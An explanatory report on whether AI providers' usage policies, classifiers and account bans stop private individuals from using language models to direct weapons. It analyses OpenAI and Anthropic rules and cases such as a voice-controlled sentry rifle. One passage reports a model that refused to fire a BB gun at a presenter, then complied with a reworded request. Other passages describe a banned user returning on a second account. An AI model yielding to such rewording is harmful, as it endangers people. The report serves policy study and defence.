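# How well API usage policies can stop individuals from using language models to control weapons

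## How a language model can come to control a weapon

A language model is a computer program that takes in text, and often sound and images, and produces text in reply. Providers such as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, run these models on their own computers and sell access to them. Most people know the models from chat windows, but customers can also write programs that send requests to a model and receive its replies through an API (application programming interface). In return for access, they accept the provider's usage policy, its published rules on permitted and forbidden uses. The forbidden uses include weapons work. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, customers may not design weapons, write or operate software that aims or fires them, or mount them on drones.

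Embodied misuse is the harmful use of a model to direct a physical device such as a gun, a drone or a robot. This report is about how well API usage policies prevent it when the offender is a private individual. The term comes from "embodied AI", which Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, define as AI systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn through perception and action. They list deliberate physical harm among the risks, and they see more immediate danger in machines already on sale, such as AI-controlled four-legged robots and driving assistants, than in fully autonomous military robots. Their main worry is that someone will subvert a robot that a company built. A person who assembles a device at home and pays for a model by API poses a somewhat different problem, because no robot manufacturer stands between that person and the model, and the model's provider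 may be the only company able to notice the misuse.

### From an instruction to a movement

A language model can control a motor through function calling, in which the model outputs a structured command, such as an angle to turn to, and other software carries it out. Programmers routinely use function calling for harmless purposes. In the running example in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a customer's program sends the model a question about the weather in Paris and a description of a command that looks up the weather. The model outputs the command's name with "Paris" filled in as the location. The program looks up the temperature and sends it back, and the model writes a sentence for the user.

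Put a motorised camera mount in place of the weather service and the exchange keeps its form. The steps, and what the provider learns at each of them, are these:

| Step | Where it happens | What reaches the provider |
|---|---|---|
| A person speaks, types or supplies a picture | The user's device | The audio, text or images that the user's program passes on |
| The program attaches a list of available commands | The user's device | The name, description and format of each command |
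| The model outputs a command | The provider's computers | The whole output |
| Local software carries out the command | The user's device | Only the result that the program sends back |
| A motor moves | The physical world | Nothing, unless the program returns a sensor reading or a picture |

The provider cannot see the local software that carries out the model's commands. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never receives the customer's implementation of a command, only the description the customer wrote and the result the customer's program returned. An instruction to turn a motor by thirty degrees is therefore the same whether the motor carries a camera, a lamp or a rifle. The user's words, the pictures and the names of the commands can reveal the purpose.

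*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about robot safety. It argues that checking a command before the robot executes it is fundamentally insufficient, because the same action can be harmless in one physical state and dangerous in another. The paper covers accidents and attacks on robots, not owners who intend harm, but a provider's filter has the same limit because it checks the command, while the danger depends on the surroundings.

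The arrangement is much the same with speech. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* describes an interface through which a program streams audio to the model, can add text and images, and supplies the same kind of command list. When the model outputs a command, the user's program runs its own code. The voice-controlled rifle in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* worked through this interface. Every command that local software executes takes a round trip between the user's program and the model. This helps the provider, because a device that relies on the model for each movement leaves a long trail of requests.

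Some robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without a command list. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a visual encoder converts the picture into numbers, a language model combines these with the instruction, and a decoder produces the movement. In some systems the decoder divides the range of each movement into bins and generates the bins one after another, much as a language model generates words. Developers have openly released capable models of this type, including OpenVLA, which has seven billion parameters (the numerical values a model acquires in training). Someone who runs such a model on a local machine sends no data to a provider.

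### Three roles for the model

A model can interpret commands for a weapon, recognise targets for it, or help a person write its code and design its parts. The provider can prevent some of these uses more easily than others.

When the model interprets commands, the device depends on it for every new instruction, so losing access disables that function at once. Anthropic's rules for lawful machinery build on the same dependence. If hardware acts on the model's output without human approval and could injure someone, the customer must make sure that it stops or holds a safe state when the connection drops. But turning plain speech into a short structured command is not a demanding task. *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (2026) does it for industrial instructions with Llama 3 8B, a small model that users can download. Someone who loses access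 to a provider's model may therefore soon be able to restore the function with a model they run themselves.

Target recognition gives the provider better evidence than a list of commands, because a picture can show the device itself, a street, or a person in the frame. But the user's program controls which pictures the provider receives. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) explains that its voice model treats an image as a picture added to the conversation, not as a live video stream, and that the customer's application decides which images to share and when. Recognition also does not require a language model. Ma and colleagues trace the use of learned object detection in robots back to a period that began in the 1990s. A user who loses access to a hosted service can turn to that older technology, which no provider of language models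 controls.

A ban after the fact achieves least when the model's role was to help with code and design, because the user keeps what it produced. Two recent projects show how complete that product can be. In *ModuLoop* (2026), language models wrote and ran low-level control code for a robot arm without further training, and the arm calibrated itself against a camera and picked up and placed objects. The second project is the Model Hardware Standard, a specification that Anthropic is developing so that AI agents can operate laboratory and factory equipment. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* reports that Claude adjusted a laser several times, checking the effect through a camera each time, and then wrote a script that aligned the laser as a single command. The script then ran without the model reasoning at each step. Anthropic recommends such scripts for long tasks and for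 devices that must move faster than the model can respond.

If someone misused the same technique, the only record of requests would be the conversation in which the model wrote the script. That conversation may still be revealing, because people explain what they want, report what went wrong and ask again. OpenAI wrote in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that a single message may look harmless while a pattern across a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. When a model writes the script, the provider's best chance to stop misuse is to refuse to help or to notice the project before the work is finished.

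One project can use a model in all of these ways. A ban then disables the parts that need a live connection, but the user keeps the code.

### What a provider can do

The usage policy is the cheapest measure for a provider to adopt. Customers who are willing to obey can learn the rules from it, and the provider can cite it when acting against the rest. The second measure is training the model to refuse. OpenAI trains its models to decline requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still answering factual or historical questions about it.

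Providers also filter requests as they arrive, using classifiers, which are automated systems that label requests or accounts as likely or unlikely to break a rule. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, each of which detects one type of violation while the conversation continues. When one flags a request, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. OpenAI runs classifiers over live voice sessions and can halt a conversation that violates its guidelines.

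Some misuse shows only across many requests, so Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries for signs of account-level misuse. It developed this method for hacking and for models that operate a computer's desktop, not for models that control motors. At OpenAI, trained staff review flagged accounts in context. The company also acts on reports from users and third parties, according to its content moderation page, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*. Physical devices are a newer concern. When Anthropic opened the preview of its hardware standard, it was still working on a plan to extend its safeguards and enforcement to misuse in the physical world.

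Once a provider has found a violation, it can warn the customer, slow or limit the service, suspend the account or close it (an account ban). For violent misuse, OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts and try to detect new ones, and the user can appeal. As a last resort, a provider can report a user to law enforcement on its own initiative (a police referral). OpenAI does this when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Unlike the other measures, a referral can lead to action against the person, beyond the loss of access to a service.

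Most of these instruments depend on the model being hosted, which means users can reach it only through a provider's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own machine. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests and attach conditions to its licence, but cannot see requests made to a private copy and has no user account to close.

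### When a ban prevents harm

A provider may ban many people and prevent little. To stop an attempt, the provider has to detect the misuse in time, the ban has to hold, and the person must not carry on by substitution, that is, with another account, provider or model. Let *d* be the share of attempts that the provider detects in time, *c* the share of the resulting bans that hold, and *s* the share of the people shut out by those bans who carry on by other means. Then

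share of attempts prevented = *d* × *c* × (1 − *s*)

A return to the same provider under a new account counts as a ban that failed to hold, and lowers *c*. A move to another provider, or to a model on the user's own machine, is counted only in *s*, so that nothing is counted twice.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that individuals make 100 attempts to run a weapon with a hosted model. The provider detects 50 of them in time (*d* = 0.5) and bans the users. Of the 50 bans, 35 hold (*c* = 0.7). Of those 35 people, 28 switch to something else (*s* = 0.8) and 7 give up. The bans therefore prevent 0.5 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.07, or 7% of the attempts, even though the provider detected half of them.

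With the same invented numbers, detecting every attempt would raise the result from 7% to 14%. If every ban also held, the result would reach 20%, the most possible without reducing substitution, because it cannot exceed 1 − *s*. Cutting substitution from 0.8 to 0.4, with detection and bans unchanged, would raise the result from 7% to 21%. A provider controls much of *d* and some of *c*, but has little influence over *s*, which depends on what other companies offer and what people can download.

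How long a provider has to stop a user depends on what the model does. If the model interprets commands, the provider has until the first harmful movement. If it writes code, the provider has only until the user has a working version. Even a justified ban the next day may prevent nothing, because the user can run the code without the model.

Each figure is also conditional on the step before it. The people a provider detects are probably less careful than those it misses, so *c* applies to the bans that providers actually issue, not to those they would issue if they caught everyone. Better enforcement can also change the figures. If a provider gets better at keeping banned users out, the people it newly excludes are those who would have come back, and they may well be more persistent than average in looking for a replacement. In that case *s* would rise along with *c*, which would cancel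 part of the gain.

The formula covers only account bans. It leaves out people who give up because the model refused to help, and people who never try because they expect the provider to catch or report them. It also leaves out police referrals, which can stop someone who would have gone elsewhere after a ban. The formula doesn't account for delay, so a person who loses a month finding a replacement counts as not prevented, even if the plan would have been more dangerous a month earlier.

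## What the providers' rules forbid

The formula applies only if a weapon project breaks the provider's rules. A gun project does, because OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to develop or operate guns with their models, and neither makes an exception for lawful owners. The exact wording of the rules matters more for borderline devices, such as a paintball turret, and for customers with enough bargaining power to negotiate different terms.

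### OpenAI's single line on weapons

OpenAI covers weapons in one line of a long list. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, bar customers from using its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). The line is identical in *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025.

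OpenAI's earlier policy, in force until 10 January 2024, prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples (Biddle, 2024, *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, The Intercept). OpenAI then dropped the military example but kept a general rule against using the service to harm oneself or others. The Independent reported that the examples under this rule included using the service to "develop or use weapons". Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, described the new universal prohibitions as the old restrictions, rephrased and with added examples. Press coverage focused on possible military customers, but for private individuals the new policy was, if anything, stricter, because it named the use of weapons as well as their development.

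In its changelog, OpenAI describes the next revision, dated 29 January 2025, only as a clarification of prohibitions under applicable laws. The October 2025 version set one list of rules for all products, so the weapons rule applies both to people using ChatGPT and to people writing programs that use the API.

According to the same changelog, OpenAI once required developers to submit their applications for review. In October 2022 it let them launch without waiting for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring registration and switched to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. Since then, a person who connects the API to a motor has not had to tell OpenAI beforehand what the program is for.

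OpenAI does not define "weapon" or limit "procurement" and "use" to illegal conduct. Read literally, the line covers a hunter who asks for help choosing a legal rifle. OpenAI does not seem to apply it that strictly. It still answers factual questions about violence, and Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) describes limits on weapons information that apply to teenagers. What the line forbids adults to do therefore depends a good deal on how OpenAI interprets it.

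### Anthropic's longer list

Anthropic's rules, by contrast, are specific. According to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*, they used to forbid customers to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute" weapons and other systems designed to harm or kill people. A later version, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, added the design of "weaponization and delivery processes". That clause did not mention drones or aiming software.

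Anthropic's current policy, published on 8 October 2026 and in effect since 12 November, bans aiming software and armed drones. It now also forbids using Anthropic's models to test weapons or develop components for them, and extends the ban to "retrofitted hardware" designed to deliver lethal or destructive force. The mention of retrofitted hardware matters because private individuals are more likely to convert an ordinary motor mount or hobby drone than to build a weapon from scratch. The ban on developing components covers a user who asks the model for one part of a system and does the rest alone.

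Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, informed by misuse the company had seen over the past year, including in weapons development. The Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying a story from The Verge in *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), adds that Anthropic had found several attempts to use Claude to develop guidance or control software for weapons. It is unclear whether private individuals made any of these attempts.

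Even if the October text mostly restates what Anthropic already enforced, Cornelißen (2026) argues in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for German software teams, that a customer or a legal department can now hold an explicit clause against a team. For an individual at home, who has no legal department, the main effect is that "I only wrote the software" no longer works as a defence after the account is closed.

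Both companies also forbid evading their enforcement. Anthropic bars banned users from opening a new account or using an existing one, and bars other customers from giving them access. It also prohibits unauthorised resale of access. OpenAI forbids customers to circumvent its safeguards and requires prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. These clauses affect *c*, the share of bans that hold, only as far as the company can recognise a returning customer.

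### Requirements for machines that can injure people

The October revision also brought in rules for lawful machinery. They apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and can do any of six things, which Anthropic calls "High-risk Physical Actions":

1. move through shared space, as vehicles, drones and mobile robots do;
2. apply force that could injure someone, for example by striking, crushing or pinning;
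3. control hazardous energy or materials, such as open flame, high voltage, strong lasers or dangerous chemicals;
4. act on the human body, as drug pumps and surgical instruments do;
5. control safety systems, including alarms, fire suppression and locks that could confine a person;
6. run industrial processes in which a fault could hurt workers or the public.

The customer must have a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or the connection drops. Limits on things such as speed, force, reach, temperature or operating area must work independently of the model. For example, if a robot arm has to stay within the edges of a table, the arm itself or a separate controller must block any movement past the edge, because telling Claude to keep it there does not satisfy the rule.

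Anthropic excludes four kinds of use from these requirements:

- household devices that stay within the manufacturer's built-in limits and could at worst cause discomfort or inconvenience;
- plans, code or commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment executes them;
- monitoring equipment without controlling it;
- laboratory automation that handles non-hazardous materials inside enclosed instruments.

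These requirements are meant to prevent accidents. A duty to supervise the machine will not deter a person who means to hurt someone, and Anthropic cannot tell from the requests whether anyone is there to switch it off. The requirements may still help against misuse, because if a conversation reveals that a customer is letting Claude steer an unattended machine among people, Anthropic can act without having to establish that the machine is a weapon.

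OpenAI has no comparable section on hardware, and its closest rule is a ban on automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. The 2025 version covered only "decisions", but since November 2026 the ban has also covered actions and other steps that materially affect a person's safety. OpenAI's list of sensitive areas, which includes critical infrastructure, medicine and product safety components, only gives examples, so the company could apply the rule to a hobbyist's home-built robot. The rule does not specify what safeguards the hobbyist should install.

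The main differences between the two current texts are these:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional weapons | Ban on development, procurement and use | Ban on development, production, modification, design and testing, and on illegal acquisition |
| Weapon software and parts | No separate mention; the general ban applies | Explicit ban, including targeting and fire control |
| Armed drones and robots | No separate mention; the general ban applies | Explicit ban |
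| Unarmed machines | Human review of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas | Operator, safe stop and independent limits for six kinds of hardware |
| Private weapon projects that are legal | No exception | No exception |
| Governments | Exceptions case by case, after review | Contracts that adapt the restrictions |
| Sanctions | Loss of access or other penalties, with a right of appeal | Warning, throttling, limits, suspension or termination |

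### Four projects near the line

In the clearest of the four cases, someone has a model write code for a motorised gun mount and checks every line before running it. Anthropic forbids code that aims or fires the gun, however carefully the user reviews it. Its weapons ban applies to every user and every use, and Anthropic repeats the ban in a reminder directly below the six kinds of hardware. The exclusion for reviewed code lifts only the requirements for physical actions. OpenAI also forbids the project, as weapons development.

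A paintball turret is harder to classify, since neither company defines a weapon. The turret is not obviously designed to deliver "lethal or destructive force", but Anthropic's text does not require that if a paintball gun counts as a weapon. If it does not count, the turret is probably still machinery capable of striking a person, and needs an operator who can stop it. An owner who leaves the turret unattended to shoot at whoever comes up the drive would fail that condition. Doing so might also amount to violence or intimidation, which both companies forbid. Providers have a good reason to read "weapon" broadly, because software that aims a paintball gun can also aim a rifle, but a broad reading means that some people lose their accounts over a toy.

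OpenAI's policy doesn't clearly forbid using a model to control a laser that scares birds off a field. Under Anthropic's policy, a laser above eye- and skin-safe levels falls into the third group of hardware. The farmer then needs someone able to switch it off, and any limit on where the beam may point has to work independently of Claude. A weaker laser may not be subject to the requirements at all. However, Anthropic's ban on violence also covers intimidating animals, so its wording would allow Anthropic to close the farmer's account for scaring birds, though that seems unlikely.

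Whether a drone may follow a person depends largely on consent. Anthropic forbids customers to track people's location or movements without their consent, but permits consumer apps in which the user has opted in. A runner may therefore have a drone film her training. Because the drone moves through shared space, the operator and the independent limits are still necessary if it acts on Claude's output without approval. An owner who has the same drone follow a former partner without their consent breaks the rules. OpenAI likewise forbids monitoring people's private information without authorisation. It also forbids real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with no exception for consent, so even the runner could break its rules if her drone recognised her face. The provider may receive much the same pictures from the runner and the stalker, and these do not show whether the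 person filmed has consented.

Vague wording does not limit the companies much. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, so it could cut off access for the paintball turret without deciding whether the turret is a weapon. Anthropic can limit or end access if it only suspects a violation. The uncertainty is mostly a problem for customers, who can't know in advance how the company will see their project.

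### Exceptions for governments

Governments can get different terms. Anthropic may sign contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's public mission and legal authorities, if it judges the contractual limits and safeguards adequate. National security, intelligence and law enforcement work needs OpenAI's review and approval, and OpenAI may exempt specific partners from certain rules. Such an exemption covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the national security rules as existing principles now written into the policy.

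A private person has little leverage to negotiate exceptions. Anthropic lets individual customers apply for adjusted safeguards in some fields, but it names programmes only for cybersecurity and the life sciences. It names none for robotics or firearms, so a licensed gunsmith has no obvious place to apply. The gunsmith can still use Claude for accounting, because Anthropic restricts particular uses rather than whole industries.

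The companies' reasons for dealing with governments go back to the 2024 rewrite. In EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording*, an OpenAI spokesperson says that some national security work fits the company's mission, such as a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on. The spokesperson argued that the old word "military" left it unclear whether OpenAI allowed such work. The company declined to say whether its remaining ban on harming others covered every military use short of weapons development.

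In IBTimes UK's *Why Is Tech Giant OpenAI Weakening Firm's Stance Against Business With Militaries?*, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University, calls it disingenuous to contribute to "warfighting platforms" while claiming no part in developing or using weapons. Anthropic has drawn similar criticism more recently. In *Anthropic’s prospectus*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argues that the prospectus for the company's public share offering reveals the limits of AI safeguards and human oversight in war.

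The exceptions have limits. In a statement on its agreement with the US Department of War, OpenAI ruled out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, conduct mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes automated decisions. It defended the agreement partly by criticising other AI companies for relying on usage policies as their main safeguard in national security work. That criticism applies at least as strongly to relying on usage policies for private customers, because a provider usually knows far less about them than about a government department.

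A hobbyist who dislikes a provider's rules can only switch providers, but a government may also push back. Anthropic did not want its models to make decisions to kill without human oversight, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, as Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) recounts.

There is a reasonable case for treating governments and individuals differently. A provider can verify a government department's identity, write conditions into a contract and assign staff to check them, but it can't do that for everyone who opens an account. But a government can do far more damage with a model than a person with one gun mount, which is why critics look at the military contracts first. If the companies accepted the critics' objection, they would tighten the rules for governments and leave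 those for individuals as they are.

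## The sentry rifle and other known cases

In January 2025 OpenAI enforced its weapons rule against a private individual, an engineer who publishes videos of his projects under the name STS 3D. He had connected a motorised rifle to one of the company's models so that the rifle aimed and fired on spoken command. OpenAI told him to stop and cut off his access. This is the clearest public example of a provider acting against an individual for using its model to control a weapon. OpenAI did not explain in its statement how it had found him.

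### What the model added to the rifle

The sentry rifle was a machine about the size of a washing machine with a rifle attached. Tangermann's *Engineer Creates OpenAI-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle, Rides It Like Mechanical Bull* describes the clip that made it famous. The engineer stands beside the machine and says, "ChatGPT, we're under attack from the front left and front right." He tells it to respond, and the rifle swings to either side, firing what appear to be blanks. A cheerful synthetic voice then offers more help. LatestLY describes another clip, in which he orders ChatGPT to start tracking the colour black and the gun fires at black balloons.

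The engineer seems to have added the language model late in the project. A list of his uploads accompanies STS 3D's *Here's a quick update on Sentradel, the new company I’m starting*. The list has no dates but apparently runs from newest to oldest, since part 3 of the build is above part 2. If so, he first showed the construction, then a simulation of aiming and firing with a laser, then a system for managing recoil and an update on tracking, and only after that a demonstration of control by a language model.

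The sentry rifle's builder may have had most of a working gun mount before he showed a model controlling it. In that case, the model mainly added speech. According to Gizmodo, it interpreted what he said and returned directions the machine could follow. The order to track a colour probably just switched on tracking software he already had.

In the first article, Tangermann did not specify how the engineer had linked the rifle to OpenAI. Tangermann's follow-up, *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, identifies the Realtime API as the link, so the engineer's spoken orders, including what he said about being under attack, would have reached OpenAI's computers.

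### How OpenAI found out

When Tangermann asked OpenAI about the rifle, a spokesperson replied that the company had "proactively identified this violation of our policies" and told the developer to stop before receiving the inquiry. The spokesperson cited two rules then in force, one against developing or using weapons and one against automating certain systems that can affect personal safety.

If the statement is accurate, the reporter's question did not prompt the ban. OpenAI's monitoring may have flagged the requests, an employee may have seen the video, or a viewer may have reported it. "Proactively" could describe any of these. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company's misuse investigators find misuse through detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and "the open source", meaning public material. So a provider can reasonably regard a video its staff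 came across as its own discovery.

Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had viewed the video, citing the company's statement to Tangermann's outlet, Futurism. The wording Tangermann published does not mention a video, so Gizmodo may have inferred that OpenAI had seen it.

Both of the main explanations have some merit. If the engineer spoke to the model during testing as he did on camera, his messages gave a classifier plenty of evidence. But people also talk about attacks from the left and right when they play games or write scripts, and an automated system that stopped all of them would annoy many customers. The video was much easier to interpret. It showed the rifle and was spreading on social media, and the engineer addressed ChatGPT by name, so any viewer knew which company to alert.

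The timing shows a limit of the enforcement, though it does not settle the question. The engineer still had access when he filmed the demonstration, so OpenAI acted only after the model and the rifle were working together. The delay did no harm because he was firing blanks for an audience, but someone who meant to shoot a person would have had enough time. In the formula for prevented attempts, the case would not count towards *d*, the share of attempts that a provider detects in time, because OpenAI detected it too late.

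It is also less clear than the headlines suggest what access the engineer lost. OpenAI's one-sentence statement to Tangermann mentions only a notice to cease. Tangermann wrote that the company had cut off the engineer's access, and The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system* said OpenAI had revoked his API access. Neither article mentions his ordinary ChatGPT account, if he had one. The engineer's upload list includes a video about a ChatGPT add-in for design software, apparently posted after the rifle demonstration. He may have made it before the ban, or OpenAI may have let him keep using ChatGPT for harmless work. He did not answer Tangermann's requests for comment.

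Whatever the exact sanction was, it could not disable the mount. The builder still had the motors, the recoil system and any tracking software on his own machine. He lost the spoken commands, which relied on the API, but Gizmodo pointed out at the time that many open-source models could handle them instead.

### What the engineer did next

He went on to build turrets as a business. *Detect, Track, Neutralize*, an article on cheap defences against drones, reproduces his post of 11 August 2025 announcing his new company, Sentradel. His co-founder is Cameron Rowe, whose previous company supplied drones to energy firms. According to dev.ua's *American startup Sentradel showed autonomous turrets for destroying FPV drones*, the turrets use cameras and microphones to find small drones and shoot them down without human control. FPV drones are cheap and remotely piloted, and both sides use them in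 Ukraine.

Deep Tech Week's *Sentradel*, a company profile last updated in June 2026, describes a young firm that takes pre-orders for systems still in development. Customers will be able to choose between full autonomy and keeping a person involved in each engagement. These descriptions do not mention a language model.

The new business is close to one OpenAI had already entered. A month before it cut the engineer off, OpenAI announced a partnership with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drone attacks. OpenAI did not let the engineer use its models for his turret as a hobbyist, but it was willing to work on a similar problem with an established defence contractor.

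The ban therefore stopped one use of one provider's model and apparently had little effect on the larger project. This engineer could build the hardware himself and, it seems, most of the software. Someone who needed the model to do the engineering would lose much more from a ban, provided it came before the code was finished.

### A robot with a BB gun

A short search in English found only one other case of a private person using a language model to direct a gun. There are probably more, particularly on video sites and in other languages. In December 2025 the YouTube channel InsideAI published a video in which a humanoid robot called Max shoots the presenter, Jason Howell, with a BB gun. According to PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots*, the robot is apparently a Unitree G1, a model that costs about $28,000, and was on loan from a computer and robotics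 dealer. ChatGPT supplied Max's side of the conversation. It refused several times to shoot, then complied with a reworded request. Lam (2025) reported in *AI-powered humanoid robot shoots human after being persuaded* that the pellet hit Howell in the chest and startled him but did not injure him.

PC Gamer reports that a human helped to send the commands, without interfering with the model's instructions. That person could have declined to pass on the order to fire, although Lam's description of the robot as powered by ChatGPT suggests that the model controlled the trigger. The video is therefore better evidence that a model can give an order to fire when asked than that it can carry out a shooting. The video was also staged and edited, so it doesn't show how often the model would give that order.

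OpenAI may have received very little evidence of a real gun. If a person relayed the commands to the rifle, the model did not need to produce machine-readable ones, and a reviewer who read the conversation without seeing the video might well have taken it for a comedy sketch.

By 21 December the video had more than a million views, and many commenters were alarmed at how easily the refusals could be overcome. Neither PC Gamer nor Lam reports that OpenAI withdrew anything from the channel, and nothing suggests that the robot stopped working. OpenAI had possible reasons not to act, since the presenter had volunteered as the target and the company's rules do not define a weapon. It may also have acted without announcing it. The public learned that OpenAI had banned STS 3D because a reporter asked about him, and might not have learned of it otherwise.

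If OpenAI did nothing, the two cases suggest that publicity doesn't reliably lead to a ban. That inference is weak because there are only two cases and they differ in many ways. One man had a rifle and access to the API, while the other had a pellet gun, a helper and perhaps an ordinary ChatGPT account.

### Weapons software written with Claude

Anthropic has published a different group of cases, in which users had Claude write software for conventional weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* counts six cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. These are probably the attempts that preceded the company's new October 2026 wording on guidance and control software.

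The users in Yemen formed a cell in the north of the country with three weapons programmes, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile that they hoped would fly more than 2,000 kilometres. They tested a guided rocket, which failed, and did not field a working weapon, according to Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026).

These cases show that a provider can find weapons work that nobody has advertised. People developing missiles in secret have no reason to post a demonstration, so Anthropic's own tools or an intelligence partner are more likely than a viral clip to have exposed them. But three weapons programmes should produce far more suspicious conversation than one person's gun mount, and a security team has more reason to look for them. We can therefore infer little from the success against the Yemeni cell about the chance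 of catching one person working alone.

The cases also show that a model can now contribute more. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said models would not have been as good a year earlier at optimising a drone or the software on a missile. STS 3D apparently used a model as a voice interface for a machine he had largely finished. A less skilled builder today could also ask for help with the aiming and tracking, which would give the provider more conversations in which to notice the project.

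### Why the known cases are a poor sample

The rifle case shows that a provider can act against an individual. It gives almost no information about how many others the provider misses, because people who publish their projects are much easier to find than people who hide them.

An invented example shows how large the uncertainty is. One hundred people connect a hosted model to a weapon, and 4 of them post videos. The provider sees the videos and bans all 4. If its monitoring also catches 8 of the 96 who keep quiet, it has found 12% of the builders; if it catches 72, it has found 76%. Unless the provider announces the other bans, the press carries the same four stories either way, and a reader relying on them would think the provider catches everyone.

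People who publish their projects probably also have different aims from those who don't. An engineer who wants an audience, or later customers, benefits from showing his face and naming the model he used, which would not help someone planning an attack. Published cases are therefore least representative of the people who matter most for public safety. They may also be a poor guide to what happens after a ban. STS 3D carried on openly because he had a product to sell, whereas someone with worse intentions might give up at the first obstacle or move to a private model without telling anyone.

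Providers' own reports are also selective. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, warns that its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity the company has found. A missile programme in Yemen easily meets that standard, but someone trying to use Claude to aim an air rifle at squirrels probably would not, even if Anthropic had banned fifty people for similar attempts.

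None of the cases involving private individuals ended in an injury, but that is not very reassuring. So few cases could mean that hardly anyone has tried, or that many people have tried and kept quiet. If someone used such a device in an attack, investigators would have to recover and examine its software to learn that a language model had directed it. A provider could reduce the uncertainty by publishing what first alerted it to each user it banned over weapons, whether a classifier, a tip or a video. If OpenAI had done so for the rifle, the case would at least show whether its monitoring could recognise a gun from the requests alone.

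## Users banned over violence, and what happened next

The people in this section wrote to a chatbot about shooting or killing someone, but none of them connected a model to a device. One later killed eight people with ordinary guns. These cases are relevant because providers handled them with the same automated flags, human reviews and bans that they would use against someone building a gun turret. The outcomes are also better documented because police and courts became involved.

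### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Her conversations involved gun violence, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). Staff considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. The company closed the account but did not contact the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", according to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026).

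Some of the staff apparently disagreed. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered her a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, and that some wanted to alert the police but the company's leadership decided against it. Edelson is a law firm with an interest in the litigation, so its summary should be treated with some caution. But if it is broadly right, OpenAI's detection worked, and at least some reviewers saw the danger eight months ahead.

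After the ban, the Tumbler Ridge shooter set up another account and kept using ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, took two guns from her home and killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

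For months, OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return did not connect the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account to her ban, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI found the account only after the police had announced her name, which was apparently enough to identify it. It then passed the account to the police.

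This is the best-documented case of a user returning after a ban for violence. It shows that *c*, the share of bans that hold, is below one even when the ban concerns a possible killing. It can't show how far below, because the second account came to light through its owner's notorious crime. Banned users who stayed away, or who came back and hurt nobody, would probably have gone unnoticed.

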